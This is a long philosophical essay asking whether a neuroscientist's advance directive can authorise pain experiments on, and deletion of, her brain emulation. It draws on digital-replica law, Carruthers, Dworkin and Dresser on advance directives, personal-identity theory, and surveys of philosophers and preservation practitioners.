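Actors and singers have been negotiating over digital copies of themselves for several years, and American legislators have begun to regulate such copies. The federal bill, U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a new and highly realistic computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as someone's voice or visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026. Donaldson (2026) explains that the bill would give everyone, famous or not, a right to control such replicas. According to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026), people could license this right during life but not sign it away altogether, and the right would end no later than 70 years after death. A summary by an advocacy group, Free Speech Coalition's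 *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026), adds that a licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically, and last no more than ten years while the person was alive.

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a contract clause that lets a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work may be unenforceable in California if it lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the uses. Covington's *California Passes Digital Replica Legislation as Congress Considers Federal Approach* (2024) describes an alternative safeguard, in which a lawyer or a union negotiates for the performer. Mara's directive is not a performance contract, but the word "experiments" is very vague by the law's standard for describing uses.

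The state laws on replicas of dead people would probably not help her, because few neuroscientists have a likeness with commercial value. In California, anyone who puts an unauthorised replica of a dead "personality" in a film or recording owes the rights holder $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, as CDAS's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* reports. A California State Assembly committee analysis defines personalities as people whose likeness had commercial value when they died. New York has required the consent of heirs or executors for commercial replicas since December 2025, according to Mondaq's *New York Legislation Requires Disclosure On AI-generated Performers In Advertising* (2026), but Lowenstein Sandler notes a similar condition about commercial value.

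These rules fit the disposal view in one respect, because they protect the person depicted rather than the replica. But they protect only how a person looks and sounds. An emulation that communicated by text could reveal everything Mara remembered without using her face or voice. The New York rule also leaves the decision to heirs or executors, whereas Mara wrote a directive to make that decision herself.

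Chatbots modelled on the dead are closer to an emulation, since people confide in them and get answers. After Roman Mazurenko died in Moscow in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on thousands of his text messages, though he had never agreed to it. Some of his friends found the chatbot comforting, and others wanted nothing to do with it. The messages came from conversations, so the friends who supplied them gave up some of their own privacy as well as his.

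Writing about such chatbots in 2024, the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska imagined a case in which the dead person did agree. An elderly parent secretly buys a twenty-year subscription to a chatbot of themselves. After the funeral, one of the children starts receiving unwanted messages in the parent's voice, and the family can't suspend the service without breaking the contract the parent signed. The researchers argue that such a service needs consent from the people who will deal with the chatbot as well as from the person it imitates. Mara's husband, if he outlived her, could make the same complaint about an emulation that was allowed to phone him. On the disposal view, he would have a claim against the laboratory even though the emulation had none.

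### Phenumb and the harm of a thwarted desire

So far Mara has assumed that nobody can wrong a being without experience. This does not follow from IIT, which is a theory about which things have experience. Someone can accept IIT and still ask whether experience is the only thing that matters morally.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (1999), in *Sympathy and Subjectivity*, argues that a being can deserve sympathy even if it has no conscious mental states. He was writing about animals, most of which he believed to have none. His argument starts with what makes pain bad. Patients on certain types of morphine report that a pain feels exactly as it did before but no longer bothers them, and nothing bad seems to be happening to them. A masochist may even welcome the sensation. Carruthers concludes that a pain harms people only to the extent that they want not to have it, so the basic harm is the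 frustration of a desire.

Carruthers then asks whether a desire can be frustrated, in the sense that counts as harm, without any feeling of frustration. He imagines Phenumb, a man who talks, plans and cares about his projects like anyone else, but feels no satisfaction when he succeeds and no regret when he fails. Phenumb still knows when he has failed, wishes he had succeeded, and will say that he has lost something valuable. If he has struggled at a project for years and begs for help with it, Carruthers thinks we should want to help him. We would be helping him get something that matters to him, even though getting it won't give him a pleasant feeling.

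On Carruthers's definition, which doesn't mention feelings, a creature is frustrated when it wants something, believes that it does not have it, and has both the desire and the belief active in its practical reasoning at the same time. He measures the strength of a desire by what the creature would give up to satisfy it. During a pain experiment, Mara's emulation would seem to meet this definition easily. It wants the stimulation to stop, believes that it hasn't stopped, and might give up almost anything to end it. If Carruthers is right, the laboratory is harming the emulation even if IIT is true.

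His argument also weakens Mara's own claims. He thinks a frustrated desire harms someone only if they learn of it. In one example, a woman leaves Earth forever on a rocket without a radio, and lightning later destroys the statue she had commissioned of her late husband. Carruthers thinks this plainly does not harm her. By the same reasoning, nothing the laboratory does after Mara's death can harm her, because she will never find out. The laboratory could still wrong her by breaking its promise, since he allows that a breach of trust can be wrong without harming anyone. But the harm would fall on the emulation, which is nearly the reverse of what Mara believed when she signed.

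Carruthers later conceded that the bare frustration of a desire is an "extremely thin" sort of harm. In his 2004 paper, *Suffering without Subjectivity*, he tried to show that pain and grief can also be genuine suffering in a creature without experience. In an honours thesis, *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, Gidney explains that Carruthers divides such states into a perceptual component and a felt one, and attributes their awfulness to the perceptual component. An emulation could have that component, or something with the same function.

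Other philosophers base moral status on agency. Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) defends the view that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can go well or badly for it. This may be a more serious problem for Mara than Carruthers's argument. An accurate emulation could consider its reasons, make plans and refuse to take part in an experiment. If that amounts to autonomy, the laboratory would have a reason to respect its refusal whether or not the experiment hurt. Whether it does is disputed. Gidney points out that such accounts divide over whether a being can will anything without being conscious.

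### The reply that status requires experience

Mara's first reply is that Phenumb is a misleading example because he lacks only the feelings that go with success and failure. He still sees colours, hears music and feels pain, so a reader who sympathises with him is sympathising with a conscious man. If IIT is true, the emulation has no such experiences. Carruthers would answer that the colours and the music are not why we want to help Phenumb with his project. He may be right, but it is hard to be sure we would still sympathise with Phenumb without those experiences, because imagining someone usually means imagining what it is like to be them.

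Gidney also compares two beings that differ only in that one is conscious, while the other never has been or will be and does not belong to a conscious kind. He argues that the conscious one has a significantly higher moral status. Most people would probably agree, and would rescue the conscious one first. But this doesn't show that Mara's emulation may be put through a thousand pain experiments, because it could matter much less than she did and still matter enough to rule them out.

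Mara can also deny that the emulation wants anything. If a computer has no goals of its own, as some of Tononi's followers argue, there is no desire to frustrate. This reply is consistent with the rest of IIT, but it goes beyond the claim that the emulation feels nothing. Carruthers defines a desire by what it does in a creature's reasoning and choices, so somebody could accept IIT as a theory of experience and still think Carruthers is right about desires.

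François Kammerer is suspicious of the idea that experience decides who matters. In *Ethics without sentience* he complains that people treat the capacity for experience as a "magic bullet" that confers a special status, although they disagree deeply about what it is. Mara can answer with IIT's account of it, but she then has to explain why a pattern of physical causes should decide whether anyone may ignore a being that reasons, plans and asks to be left alone. She would probably say that the pattern is the pain itself, and that a pain nobody feels is not worth preventing. Many people would find that convincing, but it is a claim about ethics, and her 95% confidence in IIT does not extend to it.

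## The view that the signer decides about their own future

If Mara is wrong and the emulation has experiences, someone will feel pain during the experiments, and that person may be Mara. She would have died, spent decades as preserved tissue and then as files, and woken in a laboratory remembering the day she signed. Her directive would then be a decision about her own life, like agreeing to a risky operation. We generally let competent adults accept pain for themselves, and we admire people who do so to help strangers.

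### Why the emulation might be Mara

Most of the support for this view comes from psychological theories of personal identity, according to which a person survives if enough of their memories, intentions and character carry over from one time to the next. The links can be indirect. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six. Philosophers call such an overlapping chain psychological continuity. An accurate emulation of Mara would be psychologically continuous with her, since it would remember her last week about as well as she would have.

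Other theories are less favourable to this view. On a biological theory, a person survives only if their brain or body does, so Mara would not survive the laboratory cutting her brain into sections. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relationship is close enough. With her brain gone, the emulation would be the only candidate until the laboratory started a second copy.

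The philosopher David Chalmers considers all three. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he argues for survival by starting with a slower procedure, similar to the one in the functionalist argument about consciousness. Surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job, and after 100 months nothing biological is left. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, because if replacing so little could kill, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing all of us without our noticing. But if he survives every operation, he survives the whole process. Chalmers then imagines the surgeons finishing in hours, then minutes, then seconds, until at the limit they replace the entire brain at once. It is hard to see why speed alone should determine whether the man survives.

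A sceptic can answer that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply, though he doubts that ships are a good guide to people. The reply is a serious problem for Mara, because her laboratory builds emulations from scratch. In the gradual case, Chalmers can also rely on a single stream of consciousness running through the whole procedure, but Mara's stops when she dies. He leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing it.

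He likens reviving a preserved brain to waking somebody from a long coma. Mara's laboratory plans to build an emulation without reviving the brain, and he thinks the answer in that case depends on whether other kinds of uploading count as survival. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, apply the coma comparison directly to emulations. They say that an emulation can be conscious and can count as survival for the person it emulates. But they suggest this tentatively, as one item in a long list, and the comparison assumes part of what it is meant to show. A coma patient wakes with the same brain, so even a biological theorist agrees that the patient has survived.

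Philosophers are divided on a closely related case. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival.

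Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the psychological relation is what matters in these cases, rather than identity. One person can have that relation to several successors. If he was right, Mara has reason to care about each of her 100 copies as she would about her own future, even though branching makes it hard to say that any of them is her.

Chalmers thinks someone who leaves behind only an unconscious upload arguably no longer exists. Mara can therefore decide for her future self only if the emulation is conscious, which requires either that IIT is false or that the hardware meets IIT's conditions for consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively set IIT aside. They suggest that a plausible theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all, whereas IIT allows a system's consciousness to be high or low regardless of its psychological abilities.

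### Dworkin on decisions that outlast the person's competence

Suppose that Mara and the emulation are the same person, who once agreed to pain research and now begs the laboratory to stop. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing about dementia, developed an influential defence of holding people to their earlier decisions.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asks why we let people make decisions that are bad for them. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best, but this gives advance directives little support, because nobody is an expert on a condition they have never been in. Dworkin finds it unconvincing anyway, since we also let people do things that they admit are bad for them. Smokers who wish they didn't smoke may go on smoking, and a patient may refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it.

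Dworkin thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values, a position he calls the integrity view. Someone who writes instructions for their own dementia is deciding how their life as a whole should go, including the part they will no longer be able to direct. Doctors who ignore those instructions take that decision away from them, even if the patient now wants something else.

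Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If the man is competent when an accident leaves him needing blood, and he pleads for it, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him because his plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy. Suppose instead that the accident has also deranged him. If doctors expect him to recover his competence and be appalled that he was given blood, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy, even though he is demanding it. The earlier refusal stands because he has not changed his mind while competent.

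Dworkin later applied the idea to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day. *The problem of value change* recounts that Andrew Firlik, a medical student who had met her, thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin imagined that Margo, while competent, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she became demented, and that she later fell ill with something doctors could easily cure.

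Dworkin's answer depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests, which Bae explains in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. Experiential interests concern how life feels, and Margo's include the pleasure she takes in painting. Critical interests concern what a person believes makes their life good as a whole, such as raising children well or keeping their independence. Margo's experiential interests favour treatment, but Dworkin thought that her critical interests favoured letting her die, and that they still counted although she had forgotten them. Some would keep her alive because death is irreversible, but Dworkin replied that keeping her alive against her wishes is irreversible too (quoted in Dowie 2024, *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*).

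Dworkin's argument supports the emulation's objections against Mara's directive, because the directive would prevail only if the emulation, like Margo, could no longer judge its life as a whole. An accurate emulation could do so as well as Mara did, which puts it in the position of the competent Jehovah's Witness who pleads for blood. Dworkin would respect its objections even if the laboratory were right that it is only afraid and still has Mara's settled convictions, because he thinks that people exercise their autonomy even when they abandon their convictions in a moment of temptation.

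An experiment might leave the emulation too distressed to weigh its options. Its pleas would then have less authority on Dworkin's account, and the laboratory would have to go by the emulation's last competent decision. That might be something it said that morning rather than the document Mara signed decades before.

The emulation also differs from Margo in that it would remember its critical interests. It would want the pain to stop and would still care, as Mara did, about finding better treatments for patients. It might volunteer for some of the studies, in which case the laboratory would have the emulation's current agreement and little need for the directive.

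### Dresser's reply

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks Dworkin gives too little weight to the patient who is alive now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, as Margo can.

Psychological research supports part of her case. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, reports that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would reduce their well-being. Many people adjust to new disabilities and have a better quality of life than healthy people expect. So a person who refuses treatment in advance may be refusing a life they would have found worth living. By the time the directive applies, they may have forgotten the values that led them to sign it, and may care about other things. Dresser wants doctors and families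 to examine how each option would affect the patient now, and to reject those that would be painful or distressing.

Critics say that this considers only the quality of the present moment and leaves out the person whose life it is. The Hastings Center's *Ethical Perspectives on Advance Directives for Dementia* defends directives on the ground that memory and anticipation hold a person's life together over time. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, objects to Dworkin on behalf of the present patient. She argues that patients with dementia may still be able to form critical interests and act autonomously, so the choice is not simply between a thinking person in the past and a merely contented one in the present. Her argument is stronger for an emulation that has lost no abilities.

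If the emulation is conscious, Dresser's approach rules out the pain research, because the experiments would distress it. It also counts against deleting an emulation that is enjoying its life. But her evidence about adaptation does not fit Mara's case well. People who fear dementia tend to expect it to be worse than it is, whereas Mara expects the emulation to feel nothing. An emulation might adjust to living in a computer, as people adjust to losing a limb. It could not adjust to pain experiments in the same way if the laboratory reset it to the original scan before each session, because it would not remember the earlier ones.

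Dresser also wants people who write directives to learn from those who already live with dementia, many of whom have described what it is like. The first people to sign directives for emulations will have no accounts by emulations to read.

In an experiment published in 2020, Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public about a dementia patient whose earlier instructions conflicted with what the patient now wanted. Participants who thought the patient was still their "true self", meaning who they really are deep down, tended to favour the patient's current preferences over the instructions. This is awkward for Dworkin, who thinks the directive has authority only if the patient is still the same person, because seeing the patient as the same person seems to have made participants more willing to listen to the patient. If the same holds for emulations, people who believe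 that Mara has survived may be the least willing to hold her to what she signed. But the experiment only shows what people think about patients with dementia, and cannot show that they are right.

In *Advance medical decision-making differs across first- and third-person perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues found that judgments about a participant's own future differ from judgments about a friend or a stranger. If Mara had anyone in mind when she signed, it was herself, whereas the staff who carry out her directive will be deciding about somebody else.

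### Copies that expect to end

So far the emulation has objected to what the laboratory plans. Some writers expect emulations to be much more relaxed about their own deletion.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulations, which he calls ems. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, explains that ems make "spurs" of themselves to complete a piece of work. A spur might exist for only a couple of hours of its own time. Someone who wants a copy for a longer role typically asks the original em to approve it, and the em can first ask about the job, the location and the friends the copy would have.

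An em who agrees to make a spur knows that it may find itself as the spur a moment later. It has probably made many spurs before and lives among others who do the same. To such an em, ending a spur may seem more like forgetting an afternoon than like dying.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, gives a philosophical reason for a similar attitude. In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) argues that brain preservation followed by uploading would cure death. Gleiser (2015) describes a video in which Hayworth asks whether you would be comfortable dying at gunpoint if an identical copy, with all your memories, lived on. Most people would push the gun away, which Hayworth attributes to an evolved instinct for self-preservation. If that instinct is a poor guide, ending one branch of a person may be acceptable as long as their memories persist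 in another.

This gives Mara some support on deletion, because her memories up to her death would survive in the original scan. A two-hour run would add very little to them, but a ten-year run could include a marriage, and the emulation would then have good reason to think the scan did not preserve what it cared about.

Neither Hanson nor Hayworth gives the signer much help in deciding whether to consent to pain. Pain is bad while it lasts, even if another branch of the same person continues without it. Few surgical patients would give up anaesthesia for a drug that only erased their memory of the operation afterwards.

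If employers in Hanson's society can copy anyone they like, they will tend to copy people who accept short lives and hard conditions. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass, because there would be a market for its compliance. They therefore say that informed consent cannot reliably protect digital minds, even those as intelligent as an adult human. Mara's directive carries a smaller version of the same risk. A laboratory that wanted subjects for pain research would look for signers who shared her views, and it could get all the subjects it needed by copying one neuroscientist who signed.

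### Treating a directive as a contract

Dworkin's defence depends on the earlier and later selves being the same person, and he concedes that many of his arguments would fail otherwise. Dowie follows Parfit in accepting that a patient may lose psychological continuity, and looks for a reason to honour their directive that doesn't assume they are still the same person.

Dowie argues that an advance decision can bind doctors as a contract does, even after the patient has lost the capacity to decide. A doctor offers care, the patient accepts, and the doctor receives something in return, even if the state pays. Contracts can cover the future, and some, such as life insurance policies, pay out only after a person has died. On this view, the decision applies to the later patient because she has the same social and legal identity, which depends largely on her having the same body. For example, she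 is still married to her husband and still resembles her passport photograph.

This fits Mara's case in one respect, since she made an agreement with the laboratory and each side gained something from it. But the emulation has neither the body nor the legal identity that Dowie relies on to connect the two selves. Mara's body is gone, and her legal identity as a living person ended when a doctor pronounced her dead. A legislature could give the emulation her legal identity, but it would then have to decide whether the emulation also took over her property and her marriage.

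Dowie considers a related case in which people swap bodies. She thinks this would disrupt contracts, marriages and property so badly that we would have to rethink personal identity. If someone moved their mind to a new body and lost psychological continuity in the process, there might be grounds to void their advance decision, especially if it had not described those circumstances. Mara's directive does describe an emulation, so the grounds for voiding it would be weaker.

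Even so, the contract would not entitle the laboratory to ignore a competent refusal. Dowie gives priority to the most recent self who has capacity, because that self has the latest information and is the one who suffers. She also recommends that people review their decisions from time to time. After Mara's death, the emulation could review hers as soon as it is running.

### Directives for minds that change

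An emulation could also stop resembling Mara while running. Experiments might alter its moods or memories, and years of unusual experience might change its values. In an added clause, Mara could tell the laboratory to end the experiments or restore a saved state if the emulation's character changes too much.

In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) examine a similar idea for people who link their brains through technology. In the extreme case, two people become so closely connected that they have a single set of beliefs and desires. Before merging, each could write a directive to limit how far the merger may go and specify when others should disconnect them, for instance if the merged mind abandons one partner's core values.

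The merged mind, however, may not want to separate. Zohny and Savulescu compare this to the case of a woman with Parkinson's disease whose advance directive requires any treatment to preserve her personality. Electrodes in her brain relieve her tremors but make her more impulsive and give her new interests. When doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse these changes, she refuses because she likes who she has become. Zohny and Savulescu conclude that advance directives are poorly suited to settling such cases. They also question whether a person who expects a procedure to change their values can know enough to choose the procedure rationally, since they will judge the result by values they do not yet have.

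Reversing the changes to an emulation would mean restoring an earlier saved state. To protect Mara's character, the laboratory would have to erase somebody who was content with a different one. If psychological continuity makes the emulation Mara, then the changed emulation is Mara too, because a chain of memories and intentions links it to her. Enforcing her clause would then protect an earlier stage of her life from a later one. Dworkin would allow that only if the changes had destroyed the emulation's ability to direct its own life.

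### The choice Mara did not make

Mara expected her life to end before the laboratory started the first run. When she agreed to research on pain, she thought she was deciding what would happen to a machine. The argument so far, however, has treated her signature as a decision about her own future.

This matters a great deal to Dworkin's defence, because he does not let doctors infer a directive from what a patient would probably have wanted. He requires an actual decision in which the patient contemplated the circumstances they are now in. Mara foresaw exactly what the laboratory would do when it ran her emulation in a pain experiment, but she contemplated waking up and being the one in pain only as a remote possibility. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* similarly argues that a patient's directive does not show what they really want if they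 are wrong about relevant facts of living with dementia.

The mistake would be larger in Mara's case. A patient who refuses in advance to be treated if they develop dementia may misjudge what that future will be like, but knows it will be theirs. Mara is closer to a woman who leaves her body to a medical school. The woman may have thought carefully before agreeing to let students cut her open, but if she turned out to be alive on the table, nobody would say she had volunteered for surgery without an anaesthetic.

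Mara could also have written that, if she turned out to survive as the emulation, she would still accept a certain amount of pain for the sake of patients. That would have been a decision about her own life, of the kind Dworkin wants us to respect, and she might have set much stricter limits. But she did not write this. If she does wake in the laboratory, she will remember signing the directive and can truthfully say that she never agreed to suffer.

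## The view that the emulation is someone else, whom the signer cannot bind

Mara's laboratory destroys her brain to scan it. Suppose instead that its scanner left her unharmed. On Monday she lies in the scanner and then goes home to her husband. On Tuesday the laboratory starts the emulation, which remembers lying in the scanner and finds itself in a simulated room. By evening the two have had different conversations, and from then on neither can remember what happens to the other.

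On Wednesday the laboratory phones Mara to ask if it can begin the pain research, and she agrees. If the emulation has experiences, it will feel the pain and she will not. Her consent therefore seems invalid, just as it would be if she volunteered a twin sister for an experiment, even if she knew exactly what her sister would say.

A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre also compares uploaded minds to identical twins. When an early embryo splits, the twins are alike, but neither is the very same individual as the embryo. If both were, they would be the same individual as each other, so one could not die while the other lived.

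But twins split before either has made any decisions. Mara signed her directive before the scan, when there was only one of her, and the emulation remembers signing it. That signature may have more authority than Wednesday's phone call, depending on what happens to a person whose life continues in two places.

### Parfit's divided brain

In Parfit's best-known case of this kind, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a surgeon divides a man's brain and transplants one half into each of his two brothers, whose own brains are beyond repair. Parfit assumes that either half could support the man's memories and character. Each patient wakes up believing that he is the man whose brain was divided.

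If only one transplant had worked, most people would say that the man had survived. It is hard to see how he could die because the other one worked too. He can't be just one of the two patients, since nothing favours either, and he can't be both, because they are two people who will soon lead separate lives. Parfit concludes that the man is neither, and that this matters much less than we would expect, because the man's relation to each patient contains everything that makes ordinary survival worth having.

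By the same reasoning, if Mara walks away from the scanner, the emulation is not her, and her signature cannot be its consent, no matter how much reason she has to care about its pain. Parfit also thought that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. If he was right, Mara's authority over the emulation would be limited even if it were her future self.

### Two branches with an equal claim

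Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley, who have both worked with brain preservation organisations, defend branching identity, the theory that a person can continue as both successors. Cerullo notes that patients who lose a whole hemisphere of the brain, left or right, seem to remain the same people. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have also cut the main connection between the hemispheres, and he thinks this leaves two streams of consciousness. Since either hemisphere could have continued the patient's life alone, he concludes that both do. A follower of Parfit can accept everything except that conclusion, and say that each stream has what matters in survival without being the patient.

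Most people feel sure that the real Mara is the one who went home on Monday. A common argument for this is that after the scan you would still be looking out of your own eyes. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, points out that "you" already refers to the person in the old body, so the argument assumes its conclusion. The emulation also remembers going into the scanner and sees something when it wakes.

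Wiley also imagines a scan in which the original wears a virtual reality headset that suddenly shows a new place, while the emulation wakes in a perfect simulation of the scanning room. The person in the old body would then seem to be the one who had moved. He compares branching to cell division, which produces two cells with an equal claim to descend from the first.

Wiley thinks of a person as a pattern, much as Beethoven's Fifth is one symphony however many copies of the score exist. On this view, the scan at first produces a second instance of the same pattern. Once the two instances have different experiences, there are two patterns and two people. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* uses the same distinction in an account of legal and moral responsibility.

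One difficulty with the comparison is that many people will find it hard to believe that they are abstract objects. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that nobody can upload a person unless a mind is an abstract object, whereas the leading theories of personal identity assume that a mind is a particular concrete thing. And even if Mara and the emulation begin as instances of one pattern, the laboratory would be hurting only one of them.

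### What the emulation inherits

Even if identity branches, the directive is still the emulation's own. Wiley thinks we should trace identity only backwards. We can ask who the emulation used to be, but it makes no sense to ask which of two future people Mara will become. The emulation and the woman who went home both used to be Mara, so both signed the directive.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds might share responsibilities, as people today are held responsible for what they did years ago. If Mara borrowed money the week before the scan, the lender might reasonably ask either successor to repay it, though not both.

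Unlike a debt, consent to pain can be withdrawn. Suppose the directive had allowed pain research on either successor. The woman who went home could change her mind, as research volunteers can. If the emulation has an equal claim to be Mara's successor, it should be just as free to refuse. Mara finds her directive reasonable only because she pictures herself as the one who goes home.

The equal claim also matters for deletion. On Cerullo and Wiley's view, the emulation becomes a distinct person as soon as its experiences differ from Mara's, and ending it is a death. Hayworth is less troubled by deletion, but that position depends on treating memories as most of what makes someone who they are.

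### Whether destroying the original changes anything

Wiley thinks the emulation's standing is the same whether or not the original body survives, and that destroying the original only removes a second person, who would otherwise get up from the scanner disappointed that nothing had changed. If an operator leaves that person alive against the customer's wishes, Wiley calls it "a matter for the lawyers, not the philosophers." Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that a destructive scan preserves identity exactly as well as replacing the brain bit by bit.

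Someone who thinks the emulation is a new person can accept part of this reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion. If the emulation is someone else while Mara is alive, killing her in the next room cannot turn it into her, because her death would change nothing about the emulation itself.

Closest-continuer theorists disagree, because they think whether the emulation is Mara depends on whether she has a better successor. That may be tolerable as a view of identity, but it has strange results for consent. A laboratory that would have no right to experiment on the emulation if Mara survived the scan could gain that right by choosing a scanner that killed her.

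Destroying Mara's brain would not prevent branching, because her directive allows 100 copies. Each copy will have its own experiences, and none could volunteer another for pain research. Even if Mara survived as one of them, that would not give her authority over the other 99.

### What philosophers and practitioners believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers whether a person survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed the survey. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues asked people who work in human preservation whether an optimal emulation would be genuine revival. Of the 46 people they invited, 22 replied.

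| Question | Answers from | Survival or revival | Death or no revival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | About 1,000 philosophers | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter rebuilds the body from new matter | About 1,600 philosophers | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Emulation as revival | 22 practitioners | 73% | 23% | 5% |

All the figures include people who only leaned towards an answer. The 2020 teletransporter results look less favourable to survival than those of 2009, but they do not show that philosophers have changed their minds, because the 2020 survey covered a broader group and counted skipped questions differently.

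Most of the philosophers who answered therefore reject the idea that Mara would live on as the emulation. But someone might choose "death" either because they think the emulation would feel nothing or because they think it would be a new person. In the same survey, 39% accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious and 27% rejected it, so both opinions probably have supporters. The published totals do not show how many philosophers hold each one.

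Philosophers can accept a psychological theory of identity without believing that a person would survive uploading. About 44% of the philosophers surveyed favoured such a theory, well above the share who thought that a person would survive as an emulation. Some may doubt that a computer would have any psychology to continue.

The practitioners are a small group with good reason to be hopeful. Olson observes that the aim of uploading is to move ourselves into the computer, which creating new people there would not achieve. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to work in the field are likely to be optimistic about it, and several of them have a financial interest in preservation companies. Their question also allowed for neuromorphic hardware "if necessary", so even someone who accepted IIT could have answered yes.

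Majority opinion cannot settle whether the emulation is Mara. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares personal identity with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genetics, people could reasonably have thought that a child's father was simply the man who took on the role with the mother's acceptance. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many people now care about. Kent thinks a future discovery about consciousness might similarly persuade people that a person can have only one successor, or that emulations on ordinary computers are not the people they copy.

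People's opinions matter more if identity is partly social, as Bamford and Danaher (2017) suggest in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*. A society could agree to treat the emulation as Mara when deciding who owns her house. It is harder to see how that agreement could make her consent cover the emulation's pain, which she does not feel.

Asking the emulation would not help much either. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would also be enthusiastic, because it was faithful. If Mara's emulation says that it is or isn't her, it is mostly repeating what she already believed about personal identity.

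The surveys are more useful to someone drafting a law. Because opinion is so divided, a legislature could not safely assume that the signer and the emulation are the same person, and it would need rules that protect the emulation even if they are not.

### The authority of a parent or guardian

If the emulation is someone else, Mara may still have some authority over it, as parents have over a child. A newborn cannot agree to an operation, so we let the parents agree instead.

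Parents have this power for the child's benefit. They can consent to painful surgery that will save the child's sight, but they cannot offer the child for painful experiments to help strangers, except within the narrow limits of research rules. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had taken a nine-year-old girl in her care to distribute religious magazines in the street. Justice Rutledge wrote that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of children too young to choose. If the emulation is another person, Mara's directive likewise makes a martyr of it.

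Parents sometimes have a child partly to help someone else. In 2000 Lisa and Jack Nash had a son, Adam, whom they selected as an embryo so that doctors could use blood from his umbilical cord to treat his sister's inherited anaemia. Taking the blood did Adam no harm, and the Nashes brought him up as their son. Far fewer people would defend them if the treatment had involved hurting him repeatedly.

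A guardian of an incapacitated adult faces similar limits, and has to act in that person's interests or choose as they would have chosen. Both kinds of authority normally end when the other person can decide. An accurate emulation could decide as soon as it woke, so Mara's authority could cover, at most, choices that somebody has to make before then, such as whether to create it and what surroundings to give it.

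### A review board that consents for the emulation

In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay published by the technology ethics institute IEET, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt considers "mindclones", conscious digital copies that software would build from a person's recorded memories and habits of thought. Because a mindclone cannot agree to its own creation, she proposes that an outside review board or guardian consent on its behalf, as parents do when a newborn needs experimental treatment. Whoever consents must put the mindclone's best interests ahead of the experiment's success.

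She would also have developers build up to consciousness in stages. They would first test the software's reasoning, then its emotions while no self was present to feel them, and then add the person's memories. They would connect the parts only after approval, at first briefly and only in part, as drug researchers begin with a tiny dose. If the mindclone showed signs of serious distress, they would put it to sleep.

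An emulation would be difficult to develop in this way. It reproduces a brain in which reasoning, emotion and memory share many circuits, so the laboratory could not easily switch on one without the others.

Rothblatt's test would also rule out the use Mara has in mind. A board acting for the emulation might approve a trial run to check that it woke comfortably, but not pain research that offered the emulation no benefit.

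Rothblatt argues that a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's consent, here Mara's, is enough, as it would be for cosmetic surgery. But Rothblatt still does not think people can ask a doctor to harm them unless some benefit outweighs the harm.

### Power that nobody chose to be under

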